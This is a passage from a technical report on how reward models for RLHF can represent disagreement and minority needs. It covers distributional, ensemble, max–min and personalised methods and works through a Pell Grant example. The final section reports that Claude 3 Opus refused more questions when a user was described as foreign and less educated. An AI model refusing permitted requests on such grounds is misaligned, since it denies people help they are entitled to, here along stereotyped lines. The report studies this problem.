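where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *a*'s mean is 1 point above *b*'s and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that *a* wins 92% of the time. If *a*'s standard deviation is 2 instead, the prediction falls to 69%, although the means have not moved.

A model can't learn the spread of an answer's scores from one pair of answers, because a 69% win rate could also come from two narrow curves with similar means. Comparing the answer with several rivals helps to distinguish wide curves from narrow ones. Suppose the answer's mean is 1 point above a weak rival's and 1 point below a strong rival's, and the rivals have almost no spread. If the answer's standard deviation is 0.3, it nearly always beats the weak rival and nearly always loses to the strong one. If its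 standard deviation is 3, it beats the weak rival 63% of the time and the strong one 37% of the time.

The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a fixed list of possible scores, ten in the experiments, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The model gives each answer a probability for each score, *p*(*u*ᵢ | *a*). The loss when *a* beats *b* is

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(u_i \mid a)\,p(u_j \mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

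where *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *u*ᵢ is the higher score, 0 if it is the lower and ½ if they are equal. This version can represent two opposed camps, which a single bell curve cannot. For example, an answer could have an 80% chance of the lowest score and a 20% chance of the highest. It would then win 20% of its comparisons with an answer that always scores in the middle.

In the researchers' artificial test with numbered answers, distributional preference learning correctly gave wide spreads to the answers that divided people.

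### Disagreement is different from lack of data

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow a measure from regression called explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator measures how much the mean scores differ between answers. The second term in the denominator is the average variance within each answer's spread of scores. An *r*² near 1 means that the text of an answer accounts for nearly all the variation in its value, and a low *r*² means that hidden context accounts for much of it. In the Pell Grant example, including the information makes an answer 1 unit worse for 80% of students and 20 units better for the other 20%. A model that had learned these true values would have an *r*² of about 0.07, because almost all the variation would come from students' incomes.

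The spread reflects how much people disagree, not how much data the model has seen, so it would stay wide wherever people disagreed even with unlimited comparisons. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Suppose only ten comparisons in 100,000 come from people with an unusual illness judging answers relevant to it. Nothing in the loss makes the model widen its spread to account for having so few examples. It could predict a narrow spread, and a developer might take that as a sign that nobody disagrees.

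The researchers added a small bonus for spreading probability over more scores to stabilise training of the categorical version. This bonus can widen the spread even where annotators agree.

### The 2023 experiments

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They found that most prompts in the harmlessness half tried to draw out harmful behaviour, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which standard the annotators had used. To hide the standard, they picked half of the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5 relabel them by the opposite one. The results therefore show how the method performs when the standard is hidden, and the effect in the original dataset was probably smaller.

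They trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. Explained variance fell when they combined the two kinds of label:

| Training data | *r*², mean-and-variance | *r*², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The two versions have different scales. A value of 0.53 indicates mixed standards in one and a single standard in the other, so a developer would need comparable datasets to interpret a value.

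The researchers then tested whether the spread could help a reward model avoid favoring unsafe answers. They used 187 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and counted how often the unsafe answer scored higher. They scored answers first by the mean of the spread and then by its 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of the spread falls below. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful.

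| Reward model | Training data | Unsafe answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
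| Categorical, scored by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread did not help by itself, because both versions did worse than the standard model when scored by the mean. Scoring by the low quantile instead reduced the categorical model's errors from about 60 pairs to 25, compared with 47 for the standard model. The 2-point loss in helpfulness accuracy came from switching to the categorical model, since scoring by the quantile left the accuracy unchanged.

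A bell curve shows why the rule works. Its 0.01 quantile is about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, so a wider spread lowers it. Suppose an unsafe answer does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, giving it a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a safe answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The unsafe answer has the higher mean, but the safe answer ranks higher under the rule because its 0.01 quantile is −0.2, compared with −1.3 for the unsafe one.

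The researchers did not train an assistant on these scores. Their test also suited the method, because about half of the labels came from the standard that counted against the unsafe answers.

### Why a low quantile may not protect a minority

The analysis in this part is original to this report, not taken from the papers on distributional reward models. It uses the invented figures from the Pell Grant example and assumes at first that the reward model has somehow learned every student's true values.

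A low quantile depends on which outcome is scored as zero for each person. If leaving the information out is worth zero to everyone, including it is worth −1 to high-income students and +20 to low-income students. The 0.01 quantile is −1 for including it and 0 for leaving it out, so the cautious rule leaves it out. If receiving the information is instead scored as zero for low-income students, leaving it out is worth −20 to them. The 0.01 quantile for leaving it out falls to −20, while the quantile for including it stays at −1, so the rule includes it.

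| Low-income students' zero | 0.01 quantile if included | 0.01 quantile if left out | Answer the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not receiving the information | −1 | 0 | Leave it out |
| Receiving the information | −1 | −20 | Include it |

Every student still has the same gap between the two answers, so nobody's choices have changed. Including the information raises the average by 3.2 units in both rows. Only the cautious rule gives a different result. The choice of zero reflects a view on whether the information is a bonus for low-income students or something they should have had all along. Comparisons cannot settle this, for the same reason that they cannot show who is worst off to begin with.

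The loss function does not settle it either. It treats the scores of the two answers as independent draws, as if different people had judged them, although one annotator judged both. Consider two descriptions of the same students:

- Including the information is worth −1 to 80% of students and +20 to the rest. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone.
- Including the information is worth −1 to everyone. Leaving it out is worth 0 to 80% of students and −21 to the rest.

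Both descriptions give each student the same gap between the answers, and if draws are independent, both predict that the information wins 20% of its comparisons. They therefore have the same loss, but the cautious rule leaves the information out under the first description and includes it under the second.

Comparisons with other answers would rule out some descriptions, but only by relying on the false assumption of independence. Suppose everyone prefers the slightly clearer of two versions of the answer with the grant information. If scores were drawn independently from the true spreads, the clearer version would win only 84% of the time, because a high-income student's low score for it could be compared with a low-income student's high score for the other version. To fit the unanimous choices, training has to distort the spreads, for example by narrowing them. The model would then understate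 how much the grant divides students.

The bell curve also treats an unusually large benefit as a sign of risk. With the first choice of zero, the information has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 8.4. A bell curve with those figures has a 0.01 quantile of about −16, although nobody loses more than 1. A larger gain for low-income students would lower the information's score further.

The rule does better when a minority needs protection from an answer. In the earlier example about fasting, recommending a fast is worth 1 to most users and −100 to the 2% with a dangerous condition. Its 0.01 quantile is −100, and the quantile for asking about the condition first is 0, so the rule picks asking. But if only 0.5% of users had the condition, the quantiles would be 1 for recommending the fast and 0.8 for asking, and the rule would pick the fast. The rule can also give any group larger than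 1% something close to a veto. People who strongly object to frank advice about drugs or sex could block an answer that a smaller group needs for its safety.

### What people disagree about

A wide spread does not show who disagrees or why. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in two datasets where several people judged each pair of responses. Annotators had real disagreements on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement.

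The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs. Answer length and detail contributed to 38% of disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while formatting contributed to 20% and 32%. Refusals for safety reasons accounted for 16% of disputes in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. A rule that penalises wide spreads would therefore often penalise answers whose length or layout divides people, and would treat a dislike of bullet points much like a medical need.

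Standard reward models largely missed these disagreements. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. A model trained to predict the combined ratings put the two answers 1.57 points apart on average where annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart where they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues trained other models on every annotator's judgment to predict a mean and a variance. These models were better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They preserve the disagreement, which could help a developer find pairs that need a closer look.

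*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) softens training according to how strongly annotators prefer one answer, instead of predicting a spread of scores. It converts judgments such as "slightly better" into ranges, combines the ranges into one number between 0 and 1, and trains the assistant with a version of DPO that uses this number as its target. A target near 0.5 stops the assistant from strongly favouring either answer.

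They aim to preserve minority preferences, but their method for finding the consensus gives no weight to annotators who are far from it. If four annotators clearly prefer one answer and the fifth clearly prefers the other, the fifth has no effect on the consensus estimate. Their test for disputed pairs also rewards predictions close to 50%, whatever the actual split. On a pair that divides people 80 to 20, a prediction of 50% gets a perfect score of 1, while the accurate prediction of 80% gets 0.7.

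### Quantile reward models

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses ratings instead of comparisons. Its reward model covers 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and predicts 19 quantiles for each one, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. For the 5th percentile, training penalises a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is a value that about 5% of ratings fall below. A second network takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each attribute.

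Ratings give every annotator the same labelled scale, which partly addresses the zero-point problem. A low-income student could give the lowest rating to an answer that leaves out the grant. But people use rating scales differently, and an annotator who has never heard of the grant would not know anything was missing.

The model combines attributes by taking a weighted average of their quantiles at each level. This assumes that whoever gives an answer a low rating on one attribute also gives it a low rating on the others. Suppose half of the annotators rate an answer 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every annotator's overall rating is 0.5, but the combined spread has half of its scores at 0 and half at 1. The model's output would show sharp disagreement about the answer's overall value even though the annotators agree on it.

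Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, slightly above the 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that gives one score per attribute. RewardBench counts one answer in each pair as correct, so it does not test whether the spread is accurate.

Dorka also trained an assistant with a reward that penalises low scores more than it credits high ones, so a divisive answer does worse than a uniformly average one. Its answers scored higher at the 5th to 25th percentiles than those of an assistant trained on the mean, and about the same on average. But the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the percentiles, and no people checked whether bad answers had become rarer. Dorka did not train on annotators' raw, conflicting labels, which he left to future work, so his results do not show that the predicted spread captures differences between people.

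### Ensembles that match the split of opinion

Another approach is to train several reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of models that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the Pell Grant example, four out of five equally weighted models would score the answer without the information higher, and the fifth would score it lower. The method doesn't need annotators' identities or predefined groups, but it does need to know how annotators split on each pair, which majority labels don't record.

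The developer can train an assistant on each reward model and use the set in several ways:

- **Show several answers.** Every student sees the grant information alongside the alternative.
- **Match the assistant to the user.** Low-income students get the information if the developer knows what they need or they know to ask for it.
- **Pick an assistant at random, in proportion to its weight.** Each student has a 20% chance of getting the information, so four out of five low-income students still miss it.

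The ensemble preserves the size of the minority on each pair but does not identify its members. Many different populations could produce the same splits, so the researchers do not claim that each reward model represents a real group of people. The splits also do not show how strongly people hold their preferences.

The researchers measure calibration error by squaring the difference between the two shares and averaging over all pairs. They prove that the number of reward models needed for an error of *ε* grows only in proportion to 1/*ε*, however many annotators there are. This is reassuring for common disagreements, but less so for rare needs. Ignoring a need shared by 2% of people that matters in 1% of prompts adds only about 0.02² × 0.01, or 0.000004, to the average error. To guarantee an error that low, the theorem would require on the order of 250,000 models. A small ensemble might still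 represent the need, but training it to reduce average error would do almost nothing to encourage this.

The researchers also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views and keep the ensemble approximately calibrated. They measure how extreme a model is by comparing how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator to the lowest rate any model could achieve. This can remove models that most people would find objectionable, but it can also remove a minority's view. On the Pell Grant pair alone, the model that favours the information disagrees with 80% of annotators, and the best possible model disagrees with 20%. If the developer removes any model that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one, only models that favour leaving the information out will remain. Someone with one unusual need would look much less extreme over a full range of prompts,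 so the danger is greatest for people whose needs differ on many subjects.

The researchers build an ensemble by training one reward model on the observed splits, training the next to correct the remaining error, and so on. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human judgments. They trained eight small reward models per dataset. The first two to four were enough to match the splits better than any single model that always predicts the majority choice, and adding more than about six brought little improvement.

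The comparison counts a single reward model's ranking as a unanimous vote. A Bradley–Terry model also predicts percentages, which might have matched the splits better, but it still produces only one ranking. The models in each ensemble ranked new answers differently from one another, but the researchers did not test whether any of these rankings served a particular minority.

### Spreads of any shape

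Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, criticise earlier methods for fixing the shape of the spread in advance. A bell curve, for example, has only one peak, and quantile models can predict a 10th percentile higher than the 20th. Their own model uses diffusion, a technique best known for generating images, to refine random noise in steps into a score for the answer. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form several clusters. Their criticism of distributional preference learning applies to its bell-curve version but not to its categorical version, which can also have several peaks.

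The researchers checked the predicted spreads against repeated human ratings, which is a more direct test than measuring how often a model picks the better answer. In the HelpSteer2 data with disagreements included, 43% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers measured how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. This distance was 0.80 points for the diffusion model and 1.03 for a simple baseline that gave every answer the same overall spread. For correctness ratings, the diffusion model also did better on this measure, but the baseline did better on two other measures.

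The predicted scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of answers that some people rated high for helpfulness and others rated low, and for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were within 1 point of each other. Separate clusters are therefore some evidence of disagreement, but they also often appear when people nearly agree.

Using the spread to choose between answers helped very little. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each mean, which is less cautious than using the 0.01 quantile, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. It helped more to skip the 30% of harmlessness comparisons where the model was least certain, which raised its accuracy on the rest from 74.0% to 78.5%. A developer could send the skipped cases to people who might be affected by the answer, although the developer could not tell from the spread whom to ask.

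When the training data contain only comparisons, they lack the target scores the diffusion model needs, so Wang and colleagues assign +0.5 to the chosen answer and −0.5 to the rejected one. This sets everyone's zero halfway between the two answers and treats every preference as equally strong. In the Pell Grant example, a low-income student's gain of 20 and a high-income student's loss of 1 would both become a gap of 1. Both answers would then have a 0.01 quantile of −0.5, because more than 1% of students would reject each one. The cautious rule would rank them equally, and the mean would still be higher for the answer that leaves the information out.

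## Reward models for groups and individuals

A distributional reward model can represent disagreement about an answer, but it does not identify which side the current user is on. Other designs record who made each choice and learn a separate reward for each group or person. The developer must then either combine these rewards to train one assistant or work out which reward applies to the current user.

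### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with an impossibility result for a single reward. For each group, they compare the assistant trained on everyone's pooled choices with the best assistant for that group alone. Measured by the group's own reward, the pooled assistant falls short by at least

$$C \times \varepsilon \times (1 - \eta)$$

Here *η* is the share of the feedback that comes from the group, and *ε* measures how distinctive the group's choices are. *C* depends on the reward model's features and on how strongly training keeps the assistant close to its starting model. The factor 1 − *η* is 0.8 for a group that supplies 20% of the feedback and 0.98 for one that supplies 2%. *ε* depends only on how often people choose each answer, so if a group already always picks the same answer, the bound does not grow when the group has more at stake.

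The alternative method requires data on which comparisons came from the same annotator, but not on the annotator's age, income or other traits. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The method assigns every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

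The developer then trains one assistant to maximise the lowest group's average reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_u(y)\right]$$

where *π* is the assistant, *y* is an answer and *r*<sub>u</sub> is the reward for group *u*. A penalty again keeps the assistant near its starting model. In each round, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the assistant in that group's favour.

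In the main experiment, GPT-4 played annotators from pairs of groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42.0%. With two reward models, the method sorted all 60 annotators into the correct groups after four rounds.

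Chakraborty and colleagues then trained assistants from Tulu2-7B, a small language model, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. For the smaller groups, the max–min assistant's win rates were 10 to 15 percentage points higher than those of assistants trained on a single reward learned from groups with a 10:1 imbalance. But the max–min assistant seems to have learned from groups of equal size. Its lead over an assistant trained on a single reward from equal groups was 0.8 to 8 points. Chance could account for much of that lead, because the comparison used only 50 prompts.

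### When the minority is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) tested what happens when the group that needs protection also supplies little data. They repeated an experiment on film reviews in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. With MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' results became roughly equal only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

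Each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If 2% of 100,000 comparisons come from a minority group, that group's reward model is trained on 2,000.

Their own method first learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons, then learns how much weight each group gives to each feature. The error bound for a group then depends on all 100,000 comparisons and is about seven times lower. They tested it with automatic scores in place of people:

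| Task | Minority's share of data | Minority's score, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority's score, shared features | Score with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small, but separate models did better on mathematics at minority shares of 15% and 20%. The tests also suited sharing because the groups had something in common. In this version of the review task, the majority wanted brevity, which also made up 30% of what the minority wanted. Shared features would help less with a need that nobody else has.

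### Max–min and the Pell Grant

The max–min rule compares one group's score with another's, so a given score must mean the same thing for both. Preference comparisons do not ensure this because, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge, they determine each group's reward only up to a constant, which can differ between groups. Mukherjee and colleagues assume a restricted form for the reward that makes comparing scores between groups mathematically well defined, but this assumption does not show that one point represents the same benefit to everyone.

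In the Pell Grant example, including the information costs each high-income student 1 unit and gives each low-income student 20. Suppose that the assistant includes it in a share *p* of its answers and that nothing holds it to its starting model. The best *p* under the max–min rule depends on what counts as zero:

| What counts as zero | High-income students' average | Low-income students' average | Best share *p* |
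|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the information out, for both groups | −*p* | 20*p* | 0% |
| The midpoint between the two answers | 0.5 − *p* | 20*p* − 10 | 50% |
| Each group's preferred answer | −*p* | 20*p* − 20 | 95% |

Every student would make the same choices in all three rows, so the zero-point problem with cautious quantile rules arises here too. In the first row, the assistant withholds the information under the rule meant to protect the worst-off group, because high-income students count as worse off whenever the assistant includes it.

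The third row also requires the developer to know that low-income students gain 20 times as much as high-income students lose. If both groups always choose their preferred answer, the developer cannot learn this from the comparisons. Treating the two stakes as equal would reduce the best share from 95% to 50%.

The table does not include the size of each group, so low-income students would get the same treatment if they were 2% of users instead of 20%. This is the rule's main attraction, but it would also give the same influence to a tiny group that wanted dangerous answers.

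### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace groups with a hidden variable for each person. A network called the encoder reads several comparisons by one user and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, *z*. The reward model then takes both the answer and *z* as inputs, so the same answer can get different scores for different users. Training maximises

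$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(\text{choice} \mid z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid \text{user's comparisons}) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the personal scores. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution *q* moves away from *p*, a standard distribution shared by all users. The method needs several comparisons from each person, but no demographic information.

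The researchers tested it on simulated users. In one dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the other two. In others, each user judged answers by a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With GPT-2 as the base model, the reward models predicted these percentages of choices correctly:

| Test | Single reward | Distributional preference learning | Variational preference learning |
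|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two users, helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four users, four qualities | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The researchers removed pairs on which all the users agreed. When two equally common types of user disagree about every pair, a single reward can't predict their choices correctly more than half the time, so the test greatly favours personal rewards. It still shows that predicting a spread of scores helps little in predicting one person's choice.

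The personal model learned each user's type from two to eight answers to a fixed set of questions. It still beat the other models when the researchers reversed a quarter of those answers. When they reversed half, so that the answers carried no information about the user, it matched the single reward.

Poddar and colleagues also found that different values of *z* could give rewards on very different scales. In simulated robot tasks, they replaced each raw reward with the average chance that the user would prefer that outcome to the others. This average, a Borda count for one person, puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. That makes training more stable but, like the pooled Borda count, removes most of the information about how strong each preference is.

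Later researchers found that training can produce scores that do not depend on the hidden variable *z*. According to *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this can happen because the encoder may learn poorly from noisy choices, while the reward model can predict most choices from the text of the answers alone. *VISTA* (2026) describes the result as predicting the choices of the whole population. The method then has the same problem as a pooled reward model, even though the developer collected personal data.

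One remedy is to create an imaginary opposite user by reversing all of a user's choices, then train the encoder to give the two users opposite values of *z*. *VISTA* does this and also checks how much better the predictions are with each user's own *z* than with values shuffled among users. If shuffling makes no difference, the model is not using *z*.

### PAL

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each person as a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version, a prototype is an ideal point in a space of answers, and a person prefers answers closer to their own mixture of these points. In another, each prototype has its own reward *r*<sub>k</sub>, and person *i*'s reward is a weighted average:

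$$r_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, r_k(x), \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} = 1$$

Training fits the prototypes to everyone's comparisons and each person's weights to that person's own comparisons. For a new user, the developer keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only the weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simple version and a large enough pool, the number of comparisons needed per person grows with the number of prototypes, *K*, rather than with the much larger number of features that represent each answer.

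PAL, a personalised reward model, was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with artificial groups in which a majority preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. It predicted 92.8% of choices by users from the training data and, after ten comparisons from each new user, 91.6% of new users' choices. An earlier personalised method reached 91.0% for known users but only 55.3% for new ones. Length is an unusually easy preference to detect, so these results are weak evidence that PAL can detect needs that users rarely express.

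PAL was also slightly more accurate than the best earlier method at predicting which computer-generated images real people preferred (70.0% against 68.0%). But it could beat earlier methods with only one prototype, so the improvement did not require personalisation. The researchers suspect that strict labelling instructions made annotators' choices too uniform.

Weighting the prototypes cannot produce a preference that none of them contains. If every prototype in the Pell Grant example scores the answer that omits the grant higher, every weighted average does too. The reward would then favour that answer for a low-income student, however many questions the student answered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest adding new prototypes over time.

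### Later comparisons between methods

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) compared a pooled reward model, separate models for each person, and a personalised model that shares data between people. The personalised model had the highest overall accuracy, followed by the separate models. But for users with minority preferences, the separate models preserved those preferences, the personalised model did so only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them. A developer who chose a method by average accuracy would therefore pick one that served these users less well than separate models.

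The same comparison measured a "personalization tax", a loss of accuracy on RewardBench. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that variational preference learning broke down numerically in two simulated control tasks and that its own methods worked better for new users.

Rankings of the methods can depend on how researchers implement them. *PerSPL* (2026) runs variational preference learning and PAL with the small, older language models from their original code, while most of the competing methods use features from a newer, larger model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) changes PAL so that a network predicts a user's weights from their five most recent posts. A low score in either comparison may partly reflect these choices.

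### Rewards for countries and cultures

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, train a separate reward model for each country. They start from a general reward model and the choices of PRISM participants in Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. First they discard the pairs on which a participant agrees with the general model, because these add little about the country. They then give each remaining pair a weight of

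$$\min\left(e^{(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

where *r* is the general model's score and *β* controls how sharply the weights fall. With *β* = 1, a choice counts for 61% if the general model scores the rejected answer 0.5 points higher, and for 5% if it scores it 3 points higher. The researchers want to keep subtle cultural differences while limiting the effect of errors and extreme views.

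Averaged over the seven countries, the general model predicted 58.6% of participants' choices. Ordinary training on each country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4%. On a test set of preferences distinctive to each country, that version scored only 28.7%. Discarding the agreed pairs without reweighting the rest gave 63.0% on that test set but 46.9% overall. Oh and colleagues caution that a very high score on distinctive preferences may indicate a biased model.

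This weighting could work against atypical users, because the rarer a need is, the more the formula treats it like an error. Suppose a developer treated low-income students as a separate group and used the pooled reward from the Pell Grant example as the general model. The pooled score for the information is 1.39 points lower than for the alternative, so with *β* = 1 each low-income student's choice would count for a quarter of its normal weight. If only 2% of students were low-income, each choice would count for about 2% of its normal weight.

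### Pareto and proportional rules

Pareto methods also aim to be fair to several groups, but instead of maximising the lowest score, they look for an assistant that cannot be improved for one group without making it worse for another. Poddar and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Boldi and others that applies this idea to preferences with hidden context. In the Pell Grant example, including the information is best for low-income students and leaving it out is best for high-income students, so both options meet the Pareto condition, as does any mixture of the two. The condition rules out an answer that is worse for everyone, such as one with the wrong application deadline, but it does not determine whether to include the grant information.

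A population-proportional method gives each answer in proportion to how many people favour it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) call this general aim distributional pluralism in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Under such a method, the assistant would include the grant information 20% of the time. If it did so at random, as when a developer samples from a calibrated ensemble, the average benefit would be only 0.64 units.

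The survey warns that a model can match the overall proportions while getting every subgroup wrong. An assistant could give the grant information to a quarter of high-income students and no low-income students, and still include it in exactly 20% of answers.

### Who took part in the tests

Most of the evidence comes from artificial users with simple, stable preferences:

| Method | What the developer must record | Whose preferences the researchers used |
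|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which comparisons share an annotator | GPT-4 playing annotators; automatic scores for sentiment and length |
| Shared features | Each annotator's group | Automatic scores, such as for length and correctness |
| Variational preference learning | Several comparisons per person | Simulated users |
| PAL | Several comparisons per person | Artificial groups for text; real people for images |
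| Country reward models | Each annotator's country | Real PRISM participants |

None of these tests specifically recruited vulnerable people or measured whether an answer met a user's need. Some PRISM participants may well have been vulnerable, but grouping results by country would not show how well the reward models worked for those participants.

### What it is worth to recognise the user

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* makes the most direct case for individual rewards, arguing that personalisation can improve answers for people with minority preferences without making answers worse for the majority. It also cites gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks.

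The Pell Grant example shows both the promise and a condition. If the assistant gives the information to every low-income student and nobody else, the average benefit is 4 units, compared with 3.2 for telling everyone and 0 for telling no one. Now suppose that it correctly recognises a share *t* of low-income students and mistakes a share *f* of high-income students for low-income ones. The average benefit is

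$$0.2 \times 20 \times t - 0.8 \times 1 \times f = 4t - 0.8f$$

If the assistant correctly identifies 75% of the students in each group, the average is 2.8, which is worse than giving everyone the information. Even if it never misjudges a high-income student, it must recognise more than 80% of low-income students to do better than giving everyone the information.

The assistant could do better by including the information whenever it is unsure. Including it helps a student on average if the chance that they have a low income is more than 1 in 21. But the developer can't set this threshold without knowing how much is at stake for each group. A reward model trained to predict choices treats leaving the information out for a low-income student and annoying a high-income student with it as equally serious errors.

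### Small groups and needs that cut across them

Dividing people into finer groups can make a distinctive need easier to see, but leaves less data about each group. Wu and Bodhwani note that an estimate for people of a certain age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer respondents than one for a gender alone. The main technical way to address this is to use shared features and prototypes, so that each person's data only has to determine a few weights.

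This reply is weaker for rare needs. In the earlier example, only about ten of the 100,000 comparisons came from people with the rare need judging a relevant prompt. Their other comparisons may reveal their taste in style very accurately, but not what they need when the rare subject comes up.

People in the same preference group can also have different needs. MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator to one group based on all of their choices. Suppose a low-income student who likes short answers makes 95 comparisons about style and five about money. The method will probably group this student with other people who like short answers, most of whom don't need financial advice. Variational preference learning and PAL can represent a person who both likes short answers and needs financial advice. But both methods learn which differences matter by predicting choices across the whole dataset, so common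 differences in taste have more influence than rare needs.

A person's needs can also change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes that assistants adapt separately to the immediate situation, the current session and long-term habits. That would help someone who has just lost a job, if the assistant gives more weight to the new circumstances than to years of earlier choices.

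### New users, privacy and disclosure

A new user has no history from which to infer a reward. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with the average of known users, but this restores the pooled preferences that personalisation was supposed to replace. PAL needed about 20 comparisons per new user to match its accuracy for known users. A new user who asks one urgent question about a symptom will not have provided those comparisons.

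Better questions can reduce the burden on users. In simulated tasks, Poddar and colleagues reached the same performance with half as many comparisons by choosing the ones expected to reveal the most about *z*. In a real conversation, the assistant can also ask about a need directly. A student can answer "Would you like information about financial aid?" in one reply, without stating a family income.

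Variational preference learning does not ask for personal details, but it can still expose them. A few choices between answers about fees and part-time work might reveal a student's income without the student realising it. People who fear the consequences of disclosure, such as undocumented migrants or those hiding an illness from an employer, may withhold the signals that would get them better answers.

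One technical response is federated learning, which trains models on users' own devices and keeps their raw data there. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts the hidden-variable method to federated learning, with a separate distribution for each participant. Keeping the comparisons on a device limits who can read them, but the inferred variable is still a record of the person, and the assistant must use it to personalise answers.

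### Stereotypes and tailored flattery

Instead of waiting for comparisons, a developer could use labels such as age or country. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given a demographic label can rely on stereotypes instead of what members of the group prefer. They recommend using such labels to define and audit a population, without assuming that its members share one view. Earlier tests of finished assistants give reason for concern, since Claude 3 Opus refused more questions when a biography described the user as foreign and less educated.

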